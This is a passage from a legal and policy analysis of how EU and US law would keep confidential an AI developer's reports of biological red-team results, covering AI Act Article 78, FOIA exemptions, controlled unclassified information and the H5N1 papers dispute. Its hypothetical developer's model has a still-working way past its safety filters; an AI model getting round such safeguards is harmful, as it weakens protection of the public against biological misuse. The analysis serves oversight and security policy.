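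Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suggests two ways for the AI Office to close the gap without new legislation. It could count protein sequences as a language, because models such as ESM3 process and generate them much as a chatbot does English. Or it could use the guidelines' exception for models that fail the simple test but still show significant generality, because ESM3 works across the sequence, structure and function of proteins.

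The argument about language is weaker than the argument about generality. The Commission chose text and speech because models that generate them can usually do a wider range of tasks, not because any string of symbols counts as language. Its guidelines also exclude a model trained with 10^24 operations only to simulate weather or physical systems, and such a model is more like a protein model than a chatbot is. The argument about generality fits the Act's definition better, but it works only if the Commission accepts that a model can be general by doing many tasks within one science.

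Even if Hopkins won that argument, ESM3's developer would not automatically owe the AI Office a biological risk assessment, because training the model used only a tenth of the computing power at which the law presumes systemic risk. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the developer would mainly owe documentation on request, and it would be exempt even from that if it released the model under a free and open-source license. Article 55 would apply only if the Commission also designated ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and Hopkins points out that the criteria mention biological sequences.

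The Code covers specialized models only indirectly. It lists access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of risk, and requires testers to use tools that match those the model's users are expected to have. A signatory whose chatbot can operate a protein-design model should therefore test the two together, but nobody has to report on the protein model alone.

### The invented finding in Brussels

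Suppose the fictional developer has signed the Code and releases its model in the EU in December 2026. It notified the Commission long before, when it planned the training run, but that notification contained only an estimate of computing power.

The AI Office should have most of the finding by the release date. The Model Report would give the success rates of 40% and 20% and describe how the company ran the trial. The Code lists adequate sample sizes and statistical power among the signs of a rigorous test, so the company would have little excuse for omitting that each group had 50 people. Officials could then calculate how uncertain the doubling is. They would also receive five random samples from the trial and five from the experts' sessions, along with any hazardous transcript that influenced the company's view of the risk.

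If one way past a company's filters still works, the company would have to disclose this as a limitation of its safeguards and explain why the risk is still acceptable. The Code does not clearly require the exact wording of the bypass, though officials could ask for it. If the company used the extension of 15 business days, it would send its explanation at release and the evidence up to three weeks later. Article 55 makes all of this information subject to the Act's confidentiality rules, and the public would see only a summary.

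If the company had not signed, the AI Office might receive the same material or only a description of the company's testing program, depending on what officials requested. If a US agency had paid for the trial and classified the results before release, even a signatory would have to redact them. If the company never released the model, or sold it only outside Europe, it would not have to submit a Model Report, and the AI Office might never learn of the doubled success rate.

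## Who in the EU must keep the reports secret

The AI Office can receive hazardous transcripts and descriptions of working filter bypasses. Outside scientists who advise the office, contractors who test models on its behalf, and national authorities that need its information may read them too. Article 78 of the AI Act requires all of them to keep what they learn confidential. But the article sets no penalty for a leak, so the consequences depend on other laws and on who the leaker works for.

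### What Article 78 requires

Article 78(1) of the AI Act binds the Commission, the national authorities that police AI products, the bodies that certify those products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. They must protect trade secrets and intellectual property, inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information.

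For a biological result, security is the most important of these interests. A transcript of dangerous advice may have no commercial value, so a rule that protected only trade secrets might not cover it. The duty is also automatic, unlike the protection under the US Defense Production Act. Still, the drafters were not thinking mainly of dangerous science. Recital 167 of the AI Act describes the purpose of confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities, and Article 78 sets no technical standard for storing a hazardous document.

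Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. An official who needs only the success rates from a novice trial should not ask for the participants' chats. The limit applies to requests, so a company may still send more than officials asked for. Authorities must also protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a violation, and sometimes later, so it has a reason to keep the evidence for years.

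Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. The recipient must consult the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it, but this rule appears to apply only to certain AI systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. It gives developers no right to be consulted. Paragraph 4 leaves the authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, and paragraph 5 allows sharing with non-EU regulators under confidentiality agreements.

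Under the AI Act's *Article 113*, Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025. The European Parliament and Council's Digital Omnibus changed other dates in Article 113 but not this one. The first Model Reports under the Code of Practice therefore had Article 78's protection from the start. Some online copies of the Act incorrectly date Article 78 from August 2, 2026, which is the Act's general starting date.

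### Commission staff

EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy. *Article 339* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016) forbids them to disclose protected information "even after their duties have ceased". The treaty's main example is information about businesses, but the duty also covers other information.

An official who leaks a report risks disciplinary action, up to dismissal and a reduced pension. Neither Article 78 nor Article 339 makes the leak a crime. A prosecution would depend on national law and might require the Commission to waive the official's immunity. These sanctions are formally weaker than the Defense Production Act's criminal penalties.

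The Commission's security rules treat material like this as "sensitive non-classified information", a category that includes anything under professional secrecy. Staff may share it only with people who need it for their work, and they can add a marking with handling instructions. The details are in a Commission security notice of March 5, 2019. eu-LISA (2019), the agency that runs the EU's border databases, cites the notice as a basis for its own rules. The European Labour Authority (ELA) uses the marking "SENSITIVE". ELA (2024) tells staff to use no other security marking and reminds readers of their professional secrecy. The legal duty to keep a document secret applies even if it has no marking.

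### The scientific panel

The AI Office also takes advice from a panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission appointed them on June 1, 2026, for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They publicly declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They also sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow Article 339 and the Commission's rules on sensitive and classified information. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

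Panel members do not automatically get access to companies' documents. To ask the Commission to obtain some, the member in charge of the task needs the backing of at least a third of the panel (20 people). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only that member and up to two colleagues may read the documents, for a limited time. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

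These limits keep a transcript in few hands, but they make the panel's most important power harder to use. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert needs a majority of the panel, which is at least 31 votes. If the evidence came through the restricted procedure, at most three of those voters would have read it, and the other 28 or more would have to trust their colleagues' description. If the alert were based on published tests, all of them could read the evidence. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to close an alert or act on it, for example by demanding information or evaluating the model.

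The panel's opinions are normally public. The regulation makes exceptions for business secrets and the "strategic interests of the Union" but does not mention public security. To keep a hazardous detail out of a published opinion, officials might have to rely on Article 78 or on the members' own duty of confidentiality.

### National authorities

National authorities should rarely see a full Model Report, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. They can still learn some of its contents. National representatives sit on the European AI Board, which the AI Office must inform before acting on an alert. Article 92, as reproduced by Better Regulation, also requires the AI Office to consult the Board before evaluating a model. A national authority investigating a high-risk product can ask the AI Office for information about the model inside it.

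Article 78 binds these authorities too, but national law determines the penalty for a leak and the public's right to see the document. In Germany, an official who betrays an official secret and so endangers important public interests faces up to five years in prison. In France, breaching professional secrecy carries up to one year in prison and a fine of €15,000. Sweden's constitution gives the public a right to read documents held by authorities, including those received from companies, unless a provision of the secrecy law applies. A Swedish authority would therefore need a provision that covers the biological details in order to withhold them.

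A journalist can request the same report from several countries and needs only one of them to agree. EU law partly guards against this, since a national authority must normally consult the Commission before releasing a document that originated there. It is less clear whether this rule protects a report written by a company.

### Evaluators the Commission appoints

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, so these experts may get access to something more dangerous than a report. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluation, which prevents the company from watching the tests but also removes a record that could expose a dishonest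 evaluator.

The Commission must assess evaluators' information security before appointing them. Evaluators must keep what they learn confidential, maintain their security measures throughout, and comply with Article 339 and with Article 78's rules on limiting data to what is necessary and deleting it. An evaluator who fails to protect the information can lose the appointment. The regulation sets no fine for this failure, so any further penalty would have to come from the evaluator's contract or national law.

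The Commission must also consider an evaluator's ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, called this weaker than the rules for comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, looks back three years at its experts' jobs in the drug industry. The institute also proposed barring evaluators from joining an AI developer for 12 months after an appointment. The final regulation requires a declaration of interests but has no such bar. Unless the contract forbids it, an evaluator could therefore study the weaknesses of one company's model and join a rival soon afterwards. Only the evaluator's duty of silence would then protect the first company.

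The European Commission treats these experts separately from the outside testers whom developers hire under the Code of Practice. The hired testers' duty of secrecy comes mainly from their contracts with developers, although Article 78 might also cover them because it refers to anyone "involved in the application" of the Act.

### If someone requests the report

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public records law, lets any EU citizen or resident ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those written by companies. The requester does not have to give a reason, and the Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If the Commission refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider and then go to court or to the European Ombudsman.

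The regulation's list of exceptions includes neither Article 78 nor a "sensitive" marking. The Commission would have to find a listed exception for each part of a biological report that it wanted to withhold.

| Exception | What it could cover in a biological report | Can a public interest in disclosure override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public security | Transcripts, working filter bypasses, and details of where the model helps most | No |
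| Commercial interests | Test methods and the design of safeguards | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Evidence in an inquiry into the developer | Yes |
| The institution's decision-making | Officials' internal assessments of the report | Yes |

Public security is the strongest ground for refusing to release a report, because the Commission must refuse once it finds that release would undermine public security. The Commission still has to explain how the harm could come about, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. EU courts give institutions wide discretion on this question. Explaining the harm would be easy for a transcript of hazardous advice but difficult for the number of people in a trial.

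Commercial interests are a less reliable ground for keeping the reports secret. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release a drug company's clinical study report, because the company had not shown specifically how the release would harm it. A developer that relied on trade secrecy alone could lose for the same reason. In some fields, such as competition investigations, the courts allow the Commission to presume that disclosure would do harm without examining each document. The courts have not settled whether this presumption extends to Model Reports.

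If only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission must release the rest. A journalist who requested the fictional developer's report might get the success rates and group sizes, but not the experts' transcripts or the working bypass.

### When a report could become EU classified information

Under the Commission's 2015 security rules, information can be classified if its disclosure could harm the interests of the EU or a member state. The EU's classification rules have no equivalent of the American requirement that the government own, produce or control the information. There are four levels, from EU RESTRICTED to EU TOP SECRET. The "originator", the public body that creates the classified information or brings it into the EU's institutions, chooses the level.

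A developer is not a public body and cannot classify its own report. The Commission could arguably classify a Model Report on receipt, but it would have a better reason to classify its own analysis, such as one that combines the report with a member state's intelligence about a group planning an attack. The member state would remain the originator of that intelligence and control who sees it.

Readers need a security clearance for information classified EU CONFIDENTIAL or higher. Classifying the reports at that level would exclude AI Office scientists and panel members who lack clearance, and would reduce the number of eligible outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1963* (2019) refers to an agreement under which member states ensure that firms handling such information have suitable clearance.

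Declassifying a document does not automatically make it public. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1961* (2019) requires officials who declassify a document to consider whether it should be marked as sensitive non-classified information.

### Whether Article 78 protects companies from scrutiny

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that Article 78 favors companies over the officials who supervise them. On his reading, authorities can obtain disclosure only where it is "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct them just by calling something a trade secret. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify such a claim, after which regulators would automatically get access in a secure setting.

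Gauci misreads Article 78. The words "strictly necessary" limit what authorities may request, but the article does not entitle a company to refuse a proper request because the answer contains trade secrets. Confidentiality can even help regulators, since a developer has less reason to resist handing over a transcript that the recipient may not publish. Gauci also wants more confidential disclosure to regulators, which Article 78 is meant to protect.

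His complaint that the Act has no procedure for settling disputes over secrecy was stronger before August 2026, when the European Commission's new procedural rules took effect. The Commission can now set a deadline for a company to justify each confidentiality claim, and can treat the information as not confidential if the company does not. It can also disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. But these rules cover only documents the Commission obtains for formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. They mainly help the accused developer see the evidence against it, and give the public no right to see the file.

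The stronger criticism is that the public may never learn what officials found. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to publish a redacted summary of each evaluation, but the final regulation does not require one. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office must publish the main content of its non-compliance decisions on the AI systems it supervises, which can include a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. This duty does not cover evaluations of the model itself. The AI Office could therefore find that a model helps novices work towards a biological weapon, persuade the developer to fix it, and never tell the public. Protecting trade secrets does not justify this secrecy, because a summary can leave them out along with the hazardous details.

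## Earlier rules for sensitive information that is not classified

The United States has no equivalent of Article 78 for reports about AI models. But since the 1980s Congress has passed separate laws to protect several kinds of sensitive unclassified information, such as the weak points of chemical plants and the names of laboratories that hold dangerous germs. None of these laws mentions biological red-team results, but a reporting law could copy their terms. A dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 shows what can happen when officials lack such a law.

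### A choice between secret and open

The main precedent against a category of information between secret and public comes from university science. In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through open research. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open publication. In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

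NSDD-189 covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification, and it must consider whether classification is needed before awarding the grant. The agency may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report the research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". According to the Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data*, the wording seemed partly aimed at the "sensitive" stamp, which officials had used to deny foreigners access to certain research although no classification rule authorized it.

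There are two good reasons to distrust a middle category, though the directive states neither explicitly. First, scientists should know before they start whether they can publish, and they can't know this if an official can apply a vague label later. Second, classification is demanding and expensive, which discourages officials from using it casually. Officials are likely to apply a label without those burdens to anything that makes them uneasy.

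NSDD-189 does not cover a company's tests of its own commercial AI model, because it expressly excludes proprietary research and industrial development. It would cover a university's uplift study if a federal grant paid for the study and the team planned to publish the results. The funding agency could keep those results from the public only by classifying them or by relying on a statute that restricts them.

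Physics Today called NSDD-189's exception for statutes a loophole. It reported that Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, had noted in a covering memo that agencies could still control unclassified information where legislation allowed it. The directive is therefore a strong argument against labels that agencies invent for themselves, but a much weaker one against a reporting law passed by Congress.

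In 1986, the Reagan administration tried to create a middle category. A policy by McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, defined "sensitive but unclassified" information and called for protecting it on government computer systems. The administration withdrew the policy in March 1987 after protests, but Agres reported in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* that the National Security Agency kept its leading role in deciding how to protect such information.

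### From improvised labels to CUI

The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed revived the idea. That November Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, confirmed that NSDD-189 remained in force. But in March 2002 the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, told agencies to review how they protected information about weapons of mass destruction, and the guidance sent with his memo also covered sensitive unclassified material.

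Agencies responded by creating their own labels, such as "for official use only" and "sensitive but unclassified". In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 56 of them. By 2009 there were more than 100, many with no clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. The labels restricted too much information, because officials could withhold harmless documents by stamping them. They also gave dangerous information too little protection, because an official who received it from another agency might not know what the stamp required.

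President Obama replaced earlier labels in November 2010 with a single system for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Under Executive Order 13556, an agency may control unclassified information only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for it. If there is significant doubt, the agency must leave the information uncontrolled. The National Archives keeps a public registry of the permitted categories. Aftergood (2010), in *A New Policy on Controlled Unclassified Info*, stressed that the order banned improvised markings and put the CUI marking under outside oversight. The detailed rules followed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016).

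The definitions used by DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, divide controlled unclassified information (CUI) into two forms. Information is "CUI Basic" if the underlying law sets no specific handling rules, so the standard government-wide rules apply. It is "CUI Specified" if the law sets its own rules, with the standard ones filling any gaps. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry for chemical-terrorism vulnerability information shows that some categories contain both.

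This distinction gives legislators a simple way to protect biological reports. If a reporting law required only confidentiality, officials would handle a hazardous transcript under the same standard rules as far less dangerous files. If the law also limited the transcripts to named readers or to computers without an internet connection, those limits would become binding CUI Specified controls.

*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October 2026 that CUI regulations for contractors at most civilian agencies were still pending. The draft rules would require contractors to meet federal cybersecurity standards and report unauthorized access to CUI within 72 hours. One industry source told Starks that many contractors do not know exactly what counts as CUI, partly because agencies do not always mark it clearly. A firm that tests models for biological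 risks under a federal contract could face the same confusion unless its contract states which results are CUI.

### Four laws for particular kinds of information

Congress has often chosen to pass laws that each protect one kind of information. Four of these laws come closest to what a confidential report of biological red-team results would need.

| | Select agent data | Protected critical infrastructure information | Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information | Unclassified controlled nuclear information |
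|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Which laboratory holds which dangerous agent, its security measures, and notices of theft, loss or release | Security information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure | Chemical plants' vulnerability assessments, security plans and inspection records | Government information on nuclear facilities, their security, and weapon designs that were once classified |
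| Who may see it | Federal agencies, their contractors, and health departments in an outbreak | Officials who protect infrastructure, criminal investigators and Congress | People with a need to know, sometimes after a background check | People who need it for official work, and others whose written request an official approves |
| Penalty for a leak | None in the confidentiality clause | For federal officials, a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job | A civil penalty, and discipline for federal employees | A civil penalty of up to $319,067 (2024 figure) and possible prosecution |
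| Public records law | Exempt from FOIA | Exempt from FOIA and state laws | Exempt from FOIA and state laws | Exempt from FOIA, with review by a court |
| Use in lawsuits | No general bar | No direct use in civil cases without the company's consent | No access in unrelated cases unless the government allows it | No general bar |

Select agents are the germs and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to public health, and laboratories must register to hold them. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* bars agencies from releasing the registration data under FOIA. This is the closest precedent in subject matter, but it protects facts about places, such as which laboratory has which agent, and not what scientists learn from their experiments. It blocks release only under FOIA and sets no penalty for officials who leak the data. Its fines, up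 to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, are for breaking the laboratory rules.

If the health department passes registration data to another federal agency, the data stay exempt from records requests. A reporting law with the same clause would let CAISI send a biological finding to the health department without exposing it to new records requests. The registration law also allows the release of summary statistics, so the public can learn how many laboratories there are without learning their locations.

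The law on critical infrastructure information works most like confidential reporting, because the information starts with a private company. Under the U.S. Code (2024), the company marks its submission with a short statement that it expects protection. The submission is then exempt from FOIA, and if federal officials share it with a state, the state's records law cannot require its release either. Officials may use it only to protect infrastructure, conduct criminal investigations or answer Congress.

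The law also has a separate provision for warnings, which the Defense Production Act lacks. Officials may warn other companies, other governments or the public about a threat, as long as they protect the identity of the company that reported it and any proprietary details. If one AI developer reported a filter bypass that worked on its rivals' models, a similar clause would let officials alert the rivals without naming the source.

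The ban on using these submissions in civil cases was controversial from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* reports that public interest groups feared it would shield companies from liability under tort, environmental, consumer protection and other laws. That fear was partly justified, but the law lets anyone who obtains the same information independently use it, so a company cannot hide a damaging fact by sending it to the government. This limit would help less with a biological red-team result, because often nobody outside the company has run the test.

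Officials set the strictest handling rules for information about chemical plants' vulnerabilities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), any official or private recipient of a plant's vulnerability assessment must lock it in a safe or similar container when it is not in use, mark every page and destroy it when it is no longer needed. In proceedings to enforce the chemical security law, the U.S. Code (2023) requires courts to treat the information "as if" it were classified, and a judge can let the government give the defendant a summary instead of the document. These rules closely resemble classification, but they do not require recipients to hold clearances or the government to own the information.

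But Congress attached these protections to a temporary program. CISA, the agency in charge, announced in *Disclosure of Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* that its authority had expired on July 28, 2023 and that it could no longer enforce the program's rules. The regulation was still in the Code of Federal Regulations three years later, as *Security vulnerability assessments* shows, but the statute behind it had expired. Information about a plant's weak points is still dangerous after a program expires, and so is a transcript of biological advice. A confidentiality clause for AI reports should therefore outlast the duty to file them.

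The nuclear law has the most careful test of what deserves protection. Under the U.S. Code, the energy secretary may restrict unclassified information only if its spread could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of illegal nuclear weapons production, theft or sabotage. The secretary may compare that likelihood with what it would be if the information had never been available, which is much the same comparison an uplift study makes. The restrictions must also be the minimum needed.

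The implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) forbid officials to use the label to hide violations of law or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment, and they exempt basic scientific information. Officials cannot apply the label to a document that is already widely available, but they can still protect the same information in a document that isn't. A transcript in which a model assembles hazardous instructions from published papers could therefore qualify for protection, even though the papers would stay public.

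The label doesn't keep the information out of penalty hearings either. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations* (2024) lets the hearing officer examine it in private. A similar rule for AI would let officials prove in a closed hearing that a developer had filed a false biological report, without publishing the dangerous parts.

### The H5N1 flu papers

None of these laws helped when American officials faced a dangerous result in biology. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both teams. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one and submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other and submitted his to *Nature*.

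The researchers argued that the results would help health officials recognize a dangerous change in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that a detailed account would let someone repeat the work to do harm, or repeat it in a laboratory that couldn't contain the virus. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let others repeat the work.

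The government could only pass this on as a request, because the research was unclassified and the select agent law protected records of who held the virus, not papers about it. The editors were willing to consider the removals if the government created a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Government officials said they were working on one.

The planned system for sharing the full H5N1 papers only with scientists who needed them was never built. Somebody would have had to hold the papers, decide which scientists in which countries had a legitimate need, and stop those scientists from passing the details on. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had an obvious claim to see them. US export rules also generally exempt published research but not technical details withheld from publication, so removing the details from the papers could have made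 it illegal to send them to some of the foreign scientists who needed them.

In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu experts, concluded that a restricted-access system was not practical in the time available and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board looked at revised versions in March. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The authors had clarified their findings, and the board had heard more about the benefits for public health. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export license, which he did under protest. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

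The dispute is strong evidence that officials cannot improvise a category between classified and public after a dangerous finding has appeared. By the time the board met, Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and reviewers and editors had read both papers. The dispute is weaker evidence against confidential reporting to an agency. The plan that failed would have distributed the details to scientists around the world, and the researchers wanted to publish. AI developers usually don't want to publish their hazardous transcripts, and a single agency is much easier to secure than an international list of readers. If the agency needed advice from foreign virologists, though, it would again have to share the details internationally.

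The government's March 2012 policy on risky biological research kept the choice set by NSDD-189. Where other precautions were not enough, agencies could ask scientists to redact a paper voluntarily, classify the research or stop paying for it. They still could not require scientists to withhold an unclassified result.

### What already covers an AI biological report

The law on critical infrastructure information is the best fit today for a developer that wants to give a biological result to the federal government. The developer would mark its report as the law requires and send it to the Department of Homeland Security, which the law designates to receive such reports. The information must concern the security of critical infrastructure, which includes systems vital to public health. The developer could argue that a working filter bypass is a security flaw in an important computer system,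 or that help with a biological weapon threatens the health system.

The first argument is stronger because a filter bypass is at least a weakness in a system, though officials would have to accept that the model is critical infrastructure. The trial in which novices doubled their success rate shows what an attacker might do with the model, rather than a weakness in any hospital or network. If every fact about a possible attacker counted as infrastructure information, the category would have almost no limits. A cautious company lawyer could not promise that the transcripts would qualify.

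A report that the department compelled would get no protection, because the U.S. Code defines a submission as voluntary only if the agency has not used legal power to obtain it. A voluntary submission also does not satisfy a duty to report under another law. Results that a developer gives directly to CAISI would not normally qualify for protection either, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department.

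Other categories cover only parts of a red-team report. Rules on proprietary business information can protect a company's test methods and the design of its filters, but perhaps not a hazardous transcript. Export rules may restrict sending abroad some unpublished technical advice about dangerous agents, but they don't stop an American from reading it. The nuclear category applies only to government information about nuclear defense programs. The National Archives doesn't appear to have added a category for AI tests to the registry. The latest change in its log, from September 2022, concerns energy infrastructure.

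A federal law on biological reports would therefore need its own confidentiality clause, but Congress could copy most of the wording from existing rules. The infrastructure law has an exemption from state records laws, a criminal penalty for officials and a power to issue warnings. The nuclear law has a harm test and a ban on withholding information to hide embarrassment. The chemical rules impose duties on private recipients, whom the infrastructure law's criminal penalty does not cover.

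The bar on civil lawsuits is the hardest term to copy. It might make developers more candid, but it could also deprive victims of the best evidence that a company knew its model was dangerous. All four laws still allow Congress to see the information. A biological reporting law should too, because legislators may be the only people outside the agency who can ask what it did with a warning.

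## Does a confidential report protect a dangerous finding as well as classification does?

A confidential report can be as safe from public records requests as a classified one if legislators have written a clear exemption for it. Classification protects it better inside the government, because it requires separate computer networks and vetted readers and carries long prison terms for leaks. But neither normally protects the company's own copy of the finding, which is probably the easiest to steal.

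### Creation and transmission

When the fictional developer finishes its tests, the transcripts and the working filter bypass are on the company's computers. Classification rules can govern those computers if an agency commissioned the work. As a contractor, the company would then have to keep the results in an approved facility and show them only to cleared employees. A company that paid for its own tests chooses its own security, whether or not it later reports to officials.

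Classified documents travel over approved encrypted networks or with authorized couriers, so a company that has neither can't send one quickly. An unclassified report can go through an ordinary secure website such as Cal OES's portal. This is faster, but a flaw in the website could expose the report.

### Storage and readers

In January 2024 a hacker broke into the online tool that chemical plants had used to send the US government their security plans. CISA (2024), the agency that ran the tool, told the companies that the intruder had planted a malicious program on a gateway device and used it several times over two days. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had got past the device or taken any data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys where the intruder could not reach them. The breach potentially affected more than 100,000 people, according to SecurityWeek's *Personal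 and Chemical Facility Information Potentially Accessed in CISA Hack*, and it came days after CISA had issued an alert about the flaw the hacker exploited.

Encryption seems to have worked, which counts in favor of confidential reporting. But the tool may still have held submissions dating back to 2007, even though the program's legal authority had expired six months earlier. An agency that receives hazardous transcripts should delete them or move them offline once it is done with them.

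The best-known recent failure of classification came from an insider, Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who held a top-secret clearance and maintained classified workstations at a base in Massachusetts. From about January 2022 he posted classified material on Discord, a chat platform, first by typing it out and later by sharing images of hundreds of documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* describes hundreds of searches unrelated to his job and two warnings from superiors that he ignored. The clearance requirement and the need-to-know rule both failed to stop him, because the person who maintains a system can often read what is on it. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, more than a year after he began.

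Unclassified files are easier to leak through carelessness than classified ones. In the summer of 2025, the acting head of CISA uploaded government documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, setting off internal security alerts, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. It would be hard to make the same mistake with a classified file, because classified networks are separate from the public internet. That separation may protect a hazardous transcript more than the requirement that its readers hold a clearance.

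These cases can't show which system leaks more often, because agencies must notify people whose personal data may have leaked, while a government may never admit that a spy copied a classified file. The cases also involve different threats, since encryption stops many outside hackers but not an authorized reader. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of AI models in federal systems could make those systems a target. An attacker would have as much reason to seek a classified collection as an unclassified one.

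The evidence from the EU is also incomplete. In March 2026 attackers stole about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the cloud service behind the European Commission's public websites, and another group published it. CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, traced the theft to a tampered security tool that the Commission had installed through normal software updates. The attackers had a working key for five days before the first alerts. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected, so the theft is weak evidence of how safely the AI Office stores Model Reports.

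### Requests under public records laws

Three of FOIA's exemptions matter for a biological report, and they protect it for different reasons.

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers properly classified information. Courts usually defer to an agency's judgment of the danger, but the classification must follow the rules of the executive order on classification. If officials classified a company's privately funded trial that the government neither produced nor controlled, a journalist could argue in court that the exemption does not apply.

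Exemption 3 covers information protected by another federal law, such as the confidentiality clause of the Defense Production Act. That law must either require the agency to withhold the information or specify what the agency may withhold. A law passed after 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. This exemption is the closest match to classification because the agency has to prove only that each transcript is the kind of document the law describes, not that it is dangerous.

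Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from someone outside the federal government. It is the main protection for results that a developer volunteers to CAISI, and the Supreme Court strengthened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. Many lower courts had let agencies withhold such figures only if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The justices rejected that test 6–3 and held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*).

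The old test suited biological results badly because publishing a hazardous transcript would mainly harm the public, not the developer's competitive position. Under the new test, the developer has to show that it keeps its transcripts private, which should be easy. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the wider protection could make companies more willing to share information.

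Exemption 4 still has gaps. The information must be commercial, which is easier for a company to argue about tests of its own product than for a university team to argue about an uplift study. The Court did not decide whether information stays confidential if the government gave no assurance of privacy, so a careful developer would get one in writing. Since 2016, an agency that withholds information must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Those interests are commercial, so a risk of bioterrorism may not be enough. The exemption also does not cover an analysis that officials write themselves, unless it would reveal what the company told them.

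California's express exemption avoids most of these arguments. Because the law exempts incident reports as a category, Cal OES does not have to show that a report is commercial or that its release would do harm. But most biological test results fall outside that category, and the exemption applies only to state records requests. California law allows officials to forward incident reports to the federal government, where FOIA governs the copy. A state law does not count under Exemption 3, so a federal agency would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold the report.

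### Courts and legislators

A FOIA exemption does not stop a litigant from demanding the same document. If victims of an attack sued the fictional developer, they could ask the company for the trial data and transcripts during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. It would make little difference whether an agency also held a copy. A judge could limit access to the lawyers and their experts and seal the court's copy.

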